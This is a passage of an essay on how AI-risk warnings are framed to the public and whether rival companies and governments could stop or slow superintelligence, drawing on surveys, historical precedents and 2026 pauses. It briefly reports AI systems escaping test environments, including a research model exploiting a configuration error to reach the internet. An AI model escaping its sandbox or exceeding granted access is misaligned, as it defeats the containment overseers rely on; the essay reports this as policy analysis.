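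Their third explanation is better. An asteroid strike is as remote from most people's lives as an AI takeover, so comparing the two may make the danger easier to picture without making it feel any closer. A parent who worries about a child confiding in a chatbot doesn't need a comparison. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, jobs and children were the themes most likely to get people to act.

A comparison can still work if people recognise the situation it describes. In a pilot study described on the forum LessWrong, Wilson had people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence based on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a huge company must hire an adult to run it. Afterwards, 52 percent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal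 regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people who have just read a persuasive article tend to report that it persuaded them. But support for regulation rose along with concern, which we would not expect if the explanation had made people fatalistic. The analogy may have helped, because the child in it has a choice to make.

### When a trend seems to have a will

"AI is marching on" and "companies are improving their AI" can describe the same year of progress. In *Metaphors and the Market*, Michael Morris and colleagues (2007) studied this kind of difference in commentary on share prices. Some commentators describe an index as if it were acting on purpose, saying it climbed or fought its way up. Others describe it as an object that outside forces push about, saying it dropped or bounced. The study found that people who read the first kind of commentary were more likely to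 expect the trend to continue.

One explanation is that people assume anyone who is climbing has a destination. The same habit might make them expect AI progress to continue when a speaker describes it as having aims of its own. That expectation is close to assuming that superintelligence will be built, though it isn't quite fatalism.

Morris's result doesn't directly apply to the alien comparison. In the experiment, the trend itself seemed to have a will, whereas the alien comparison gives a will to the finished AI. A listener can believe that a superintelligence would pursue its own goals and also that Meta could decide not to build one. "Superintelligence is arriving" is more like the climbing index, because it describes the companies' progress as a journey the AI is making.

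The asteroid fits even less well. In share-price commentary, comparing prices to objects with no purpose made people less confident that a trend would continue. But people know that an asteroid, unlike a share price, keeps moving predictably, so we can't infer from the market research how the asteroid comparison affects their expectations.

### What a film can do

*Don't Look Up* is longer and more emotional than a sentence about an asteroid, so it might have a larger effect. Viewers could end up furious with the film's president and determined to prevent the same thing in real life. They could equally conclude that if the astronomers failed even with a visible comet and a working plan, nobody else has much chance.

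Other films give some reason to think that a frightening story can move people. Trippenbach and colleagues list several that drew attention to an issue or mobilised the public, including *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary about climate change. They argue that *The Day After* worked because its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. No one has comparable memories of an AI takeover or a comet strike.

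Films don't reliably affect viewers the way their makers hope, though. Shreedhar and Mourato cite an experiment by the psychologist Tobias Greitemeyer in which a film sceptical of climate change reduced viewers' concern about the environment, compared with a neutral film, while a film affirming climate change did not raise it.

A fair test of whether *Don't Look Up* makes people feel hopeless about AI would assign some people to watch it and others to watch something else. Surveying people who have already seen the film wouldn't be enough, because those who choose to watch a satire about ignored scientists probably already think that people ignore scientists. The test would also need to ask both groups about hopelessness as well as concern, because if it measured only concern, someone who left the film saying "we're doomed" would count as a success for the campaign.

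### Wanting limits without expecting them to work

Public support for limits on AI is high, which one might not expect if people had become fatalistic about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that surveys indicated most Americans supported government rules for AI. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns for such limits, polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured the fast, unregulated development then under way.

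A campaigning organisation chose those questions, and other wording might have produced a smaller majority. More importantly, the answers don't show what people expect to happen. Someone can favour a ban on superintelligence while believing that companies will build it anyway, just as people vote for candidates they expect to lose.

People can also want rules without caring much about them. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But when people named important problems without prompting, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In various polls, about 60 percent said they were concerned about losing control of AI, yet hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" until stories about chatbots and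 suicide appeared in August 2025.

People who say they are worried about superintelligent AI but do nothing may look fatalistic when they simply have more urgent worries. If so, a speaker needs to persuade them that the danger is close, and the alien message and the asteroid are both good ways to do that. If they already think the danger is close and that nothing will stop it, making it sound more urgent won't help.

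To find out which is true, a poll would have to ask the same people whether superintelligence is inevitable and whether they want limits on it. Engagious's focus groups suggest that people who think it is inevitable will often want limits anyway. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated its own companies, nothing would make China do the same. That is one of the most common reasons for calling superintelligence inevitable, but most of these men still supported a binding international agreement.

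Some of the liberals had a different doubt. They liked the proposals but feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. She presumably wanted better regulators, so she shouldn't be counted among those who had given up.

Participants in the July groups supported six proposals whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. So the comparisons may affect support for limits less than either side assumes. People may want AI companies to report accidents for the same reason they want airlines to, even if they have no view on superintelligence.

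### How people received Coxon's warning

The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 may show how a frightening warning affects a very large audience. In the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". She presented this as her impression as a reporter who covers AI. Her main evidence was a group chat message from a friend, an arts and culture journalist, asking for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it".

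In terms of Witte's model, the friend who asked this had taken in the threat and was looking for an effective response. That isn't fatalism, because people who are sure that nothing can be done don't ask what to do. Forlini complains that Coxon didn't supply an effective response. Coxon named no project that could be shut down and proposed no legislation, and he appealed mainly to other researchers at AI companies. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that it would lead to more anxiety and terrible policy.

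The complaint is partly fair, but Coxon was arguing against fatalism among researchers, the people best placed to act. He asked whether they should keep working because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. That question would be less useful to a reader outside the industry, who has no direct power to stop training a model.

Others soon proposed specific actions. Forlini reports that people on social media were telling readers to call their legislators, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence that same month. Forlini thinks there might already have been some change if Coxon had been more specific. She may be right, but she was writing only two days after his post.

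We can't learn much about the alien comparison from this, because Coxon made his remark about summoning an alien species three days after Forlini's article. By then, a plain warning that didn't mention aliens had already alarmed the public.

Coxon himself attributed the reaction to timing. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, which called his warning "not-at-all breaking news", quotes him citing recent cases of AI systems escaping from their test environments. That fits what Engagious found in August, when the attack on Hugging Face persuaded people whom famous executives hadn't. It also suggests that Trippenbach and colleagues were too pessimistic in 2025 about warnings of extinction. People will pay attention to such a warning when something in the news makes it believable, though the attention in September isn't yet the lasting mobilisation that Trippenbach and colleagues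 were writing about.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the comparisons directly without much difficulty. The opening paragraph would vary between participants, but everyone would then read the same facts about which companies are trying to build superintelligence, how much experts disagree about the danger, and what limits legislators have proposed.

| Version | Opening paragraph | Does someone on Earth cause the danger? | Does it have a mind? |
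|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Astronomers discover a large asteroid heading for Earth | No | No |
| Aliens arriving | Aliens send a message saying they will land in a few decades | No | Yes |
| Aliens being built | Companies are making alien minds in their laboratories | Yes | Yes |
| No comparison | A neutral paragraph of the same length about the history of computers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

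Participants would then say how concerned they were, whom they held responsible, whether people could still prevent a catastrophe, and which limits they supported. The question about prevention should have two parts, one about stopping anyone from building superintelligence and one about making it safe. A participant might be hopeful that engineers could make it safe but doubt that governments could stop it from being built, and a single question would hide this.

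It is important that all four versions name the companies. If only some did, a difference in blame might arise simply because people can't blame a company they haven't heard of. The critics make the stronger claim that thinking about an asteroid makes people overlook the builders even when they know who the builders are.

The two alien versions test that claim most clearly, since the only important difference between them is where the aliens come from. If people who read about arriving aliens blame the companies less and are less hopeful about prevention than people who read about aliens being built, the critics are right. The version without a comparison would then show whether describing the aliens as built merely avoids that effect or makes people more hopeful than they would have been anyway.

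To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, researchers would need about 400 people for each version, or 1,600 altogether. For a difference of 0.1, they would need about 6,300 altogether. That is large but feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi had 10,800 participants across their three experiments. Shreedhar and Mourato's results suggest planning for a small effect and measuring behaviour too. Their article about human destruction of nature raised support for policies but had no clear effect on how much people gave to charity. Researchers could give participants in the AI experiment the chance to send a message to their representative, and contact them again a month later to see whether any effects had lasted.

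The results might disappoint everybody. A comparison could raise concern but lower hope. A campaigner would then have to decide whether worrying more people is worthwhile if fewer of them think they can help. If all four versions gave nearly the same answers, people could still argue about whether the comparisons are accurate, but would have little reason to accuse each other of misleading the public.

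A study with a larger sample could usefully include the asteroid towed by a mining company, where people are to blame but the threat has no mind of its own. This would show whether naming the people responsible has the same effect in the asteroid comparison as in the alien one. If it did, speakers could keep the asteroid and add the company towing it.

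## Could superintelligence be stopped, and would rivals cooperate to stop it?

If a company were towing an asteroid towards Earth and could cut the cable, nobody would call the impact inevitable. If AI companies could stop as easily, it would be misleading to describe superintelligence as on its way. But if another company would pick up the cable within minutes, cutting it would achieve very little, and people on the ground would be right to treat the asteroid as coming.

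People who say AI companies could just stop and people who say nobody can stop superintelligence can both be right, because they often mean different things by stopping. OpenAI can stop training its own models whenever it likes. Congress and the president could enact a law making every company in the United States stop. Stopping everyone would require at least the United States and China to agree.

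### The case that nobody can stop it

In October 2025 Tegmark told The World that he had known the heads of the AI companies privately for many years. He said they usually tell him that superintelligence is "kind of inevitable", and so dangerous that they have to build it themselves because nobody else would do it safely. They can't all be right about that, but each can believe it, so they end up in a race that they fear.

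*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies in July 2026, says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, so even people near the top of a company evidently don't feel free to slow it down.

AI is also an extremely valuable product. Huamani and Chan point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition has driven many of their advances. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share sales. Competition law may be another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, even for a good reason. Amodei wrote in his September essay,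 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. None of these shows that a halt is impossible. The first is a good argument against stopping unilaterally, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that authoritarian states also keep. The other two are reasons for not wanting to stop.

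In the same essay he again objects to comparing the risk to a roll of the dice, because the risk depends on what people choose to do. He is right, but he applies this only to how companies build AI, and treats whether they build it at all as more or less settled. He does add that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race too. If he is right, people who cite competitive pressure as their reason for continuing create some of that pressure themselves, and so help make stopping look impossible.

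### The case that people could stop it

Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and their leaders can agree quickly when they want to. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. The companies also depend on equipment that few others can supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. The data centres that house the chips can use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide.

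Governments already use this bottleneck. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent remotely in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US aimed to stay ahead in the race, but a government that can find out who is renting chips abroad could use that information to enforce a limit on everyone.

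The bottleneck may not last. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a limit that works today would have to become stricter every year. Stopping exports also doesn't remove the chips already in use. If somebody eventually finds a way to build a superintelligence on a few hundred ordinary chips, counting data centres will no longer help enforce a limit.

Tegmark told The World that people can still put safeguards in place because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Once someone has, he thinks, unplugging it would be as hopeless as unplugging an invading alien fleet. His alien comparison is more careful than it first appears, because he thinks people can still decide whether the aliens come.

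He also cites human cloning as a precedent. It could have been very profitable, he says, but scientists and the public decided in the 1970s that it was disgusting, and it was eventually banned. But cloning is easy to give up because a clone takes about twenty years to reach adulthood, so a country that refuses loses nothing to its rivals for a long time. A company with a better AI model can start selling it at once.

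### What biologists did in the 1970s

A better test comes from the same decade, when biologists put off experiments they badly wanted to do. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a pioneer of the technique, and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from cancer-causing viruses. They worried that the bacteria might escape and make people ill.

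By most accounts, researchers complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with rules. They would take stricter precautions with riskier experiments and not do the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria.

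This supports Tegmark's claim that scientists can hold back from something valuable, and they did so before anyone had been harmed. But most of the work resumed within about eight months, and genetic engineering became a large industry. The pause is a better precedent for Amodei's slower pace than for a ban. Holding back was also easier for the biologists than it would be for AI companies, because they had no shareholders and a single funder had power over many of them.

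In the same field, the Soviet Union joined a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but then secretly expanded its weapons programme and used genetic engineering in it. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. The treaty had no inspectors, so other governments suspected violations but had little proof. Restraint worked among scientists who published their results but failed between military rivals who couldn't check on each other. An agreement on AI would also involve military rivals, although a large data centre should be easier to find than a germ laboratory.

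### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, though Harris had said in 2016 that there was "no brake to pull". It did so after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents look for other ways out, and they found some. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

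Anthropic held back more selectively. It delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic will wait longer if its precautions aren't ready by January. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

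Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, the group that expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. The estimates below are medians.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it as AI progress speeds up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
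| 60- to 90-day wait by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because it stops one training run while the rest of the research goes on. His figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty ranges, and he thinks this one is slightly too low. They also assume the kind of rapid self-improvement that Klainerman doubts. But even two weeks would be a small effect for a delay that made headlines around the world.

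Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it kept releasing products in the meantime. The newsletter's author still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, though they clearly didn't punish the company for it.

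These episodes show that a company in a race can slow down. OpenAI says that its pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and it remained one of the leading companies. But the pause lasted only 11 days. OpenAI stopped to repair its security and restarted once it had done so, and Anthropic plans to do much the same. Neither company was trying to prevent superintelligence from being built, so we can't infer from their pauses whether a company would give it up for good, or whether its rivals would follow.

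OpenAI says, as NDTV Profit reports, that it would abandon superintelligence if building it meant that people lost control of their future, and it wants every leading company to promise the same. It also says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals have comparable standards. A promise to stop is less useful when nobody can tell who is keeping it. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees would help, because they could tell a company's competitors whether it had stopped, even though they couldn't force it to.

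### What governments have done

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. By then Amodei was writing that the only way to make everyone comply was "to mandate it in law". David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that small developers can't afford the audits and evaluators that large companies can.

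Sacks's point about costs is a good reason to write rules that cover only the most powerful systems, as Amodei says he wants to do. The point is a weaker objection to a halt, because small developers aren't close to building a superintelligence.

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump described AI as almost entirely positive but said people had to be careful with its bad side. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that he then rejected any "globalist" regulation to control or stifle the technology and said the United States would not allow it. Sanders, who wants a ban, is counting on the new Democratic majority in Congress, but Trump could veto a ban, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

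The main obstacle to a halt in the United States is that the people in power don't want one. That may well prevent a halt for the next two years. But voters can replace a president, so this is a different kind of obstacle from an asteroid's orbit.

### Whether an outside threat would unite rivals

An asteroid or alien threat is supposed to make rivals cooperate, because everyone on Earth would be on the same side. Ronald Reagan gave the best-known version of this idea at the United Nations in September 1987, when he said he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if aliens threatened us. People tend to leave out his next remark, in which he asked whether an alien force wasn't already among us and said he meant war.

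Less than three months later, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases. They agreed to this without an outside threat. Both sides had built the weapons themselves, and each still had strong reasons to distrust the other. This makes the treaty a more useful precedent for AI than Reagan's imagined alien threat, although it came four decades into the arms race and applied to only a small share of the weapons.

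Hinton doesn't expect countries to cooperate against cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, because they want to use these on one another. But no government wants AI to take power from it, so he thinks they will work together to prevent that, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war. He also hopes that methods for making AI benevolent are largely separate from methods for making it more capable. If so, a country could share what it knows about making AI benevolent without giving away its lead in capability.

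*Don't Look Up* is less hopeful. The governments in the film all face the same comet and still can't work together.

The response to COVID-19 fell somewhere between the two. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and researchers elsewhere began designing vaccines within days. But governments blocked exports of masks and competed for the first doses. COVAX, an international programme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. The United States gave notice during the pandemic that it was leaving the World Health Organization.

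No country wanted the virus to spread, but countries still competed for scarce vaccines. Governments both fear and want superintelligence, and each of the rivals in AI hopes to own it, whereas no country expects to own an alien fleet.

### Why it matters that each side hopes to win

To see how much difference this makes, suppose two countries each choose between building a superintelligence and stopping. The invented numbers show what one country gains or loses if whoever builds it keeps control of it.

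| | The rival stops | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 0 | −10 |
| We build | +10 | 0 on average, as either could win |

If anyone loses control, both countries lose 100.

Suppose our rival stops, and building anyway is worth 10 to us if we keep control and −100 if we lose it, while stopping is worth zero. With a 5 percent chance of losing control, the expected value of building is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. That's better than zero, so we have a reason to break any agreement to stop. At 10 percent, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so we do better by stopping too. With these numbers, the change comes at about 9 percent.

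This is why Hinton's argument depends so heavily on what governments believe. A government that agrees with him about the danger can want to stop for purely selfish reasons, but one that thinks the risk is small will prefer to win. An alien arrival offers no prize, so the +10 for winning disappears and nobody has a reason to cheat, however small the danger is.

Even governments that believe in the danger may not stop. If we put the risk at 10 percent and think our rival will build a superintelligence whatever we do, our expected payoff is −10 if we build one too and −19 if we stop, so we build. Two governments could both prefer a world without superintelligence and still race to build it because neither trusts the other. Inspectors could solve that problem, but they wouldn't persuade a government that thinks the risk is only 5 percent to stop.

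The example assumes that a race is no more dangerous than one country working alone. If racing made both sides careless and doubled the risk from 10 to 20 percent, building would score −20, slightly worse than letting the rival win. People who say "if we don't, China will" rarely consider that racing could increase the risk.

### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, along with a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they used almost the same words, but the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". They agreed "to exchange views on risks and benefits". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the White House's name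 doesn't mean that they agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense, let alone to stop it.

By November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said he expected the US and China to share good ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's report that Xi wanted both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

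This gives Hinton some support, since both leaders have now said that they don't want AI making the most dangerous decisions. But they haven't given up much, because a president and a party leader would presumably want to keep command of their own armed forces even if they had no rival. "Human control" also doesn't specify which humans, so each leader can support it wholeheartedly while planning to be the one in control.

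The agreement included nothing that would have made either side give up its place in the race. The new limits on chips came three days before the meeting, and China threatened to retaliate. Back in Washington, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

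Small steps can lead to larger ones. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and then signed a limited ban on nuclear tests. But they didn't agree to let inspectors into each other's missile bases until 1987. If Coxon is right about the end of the decade, the United States and China have about four years to do something comparable.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. So he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating, and then try very hard to reach an agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

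Under Lifland's plan, the pause would end if China refused to cooperate, which answers the usual objection that a pause would let China win. But a refusal could be hard to recognise, because a government stalling for a year to catch up could look the same as one that wanted a deal. The plan therefore depends on good intelligence about Chinese data centres. It also depends on a president who is willing to try it, and Trump isn't, at least for now.

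### Evidence that would decide it

To find out whether people could stop superintelligence, governments would have to try a limit that applies to every leading company and let outsiders check compliance. A three-month pause in all the largest training runs would be a reasonable start. Inspectors could compare each data centre's electricity and chip use with what its owner reported, while a separate team tried to hide training runs from them. If the inspectors found nearly all of the hidden runs, the claim that nobody can enforce a halt would be much weaker. If hidden runs escaped detection, or if a small laboratory matched the leading models with a fraction of their computing power, the case that superintelligence is inevitable would be much stronger.

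Whether rivals would cooperate is harder to test, because governments like to announce agreements that don't require them to give anything up. One sign would be China or the United States using the new channel to report an embarrassing accident before the other side found out. A stronger sign would be either country accepting foreign inspectors, or delaying a model that could have put it ahead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could agree there to let each other's experts watch a safety test, which would reveal little but is more than either has offered so far.
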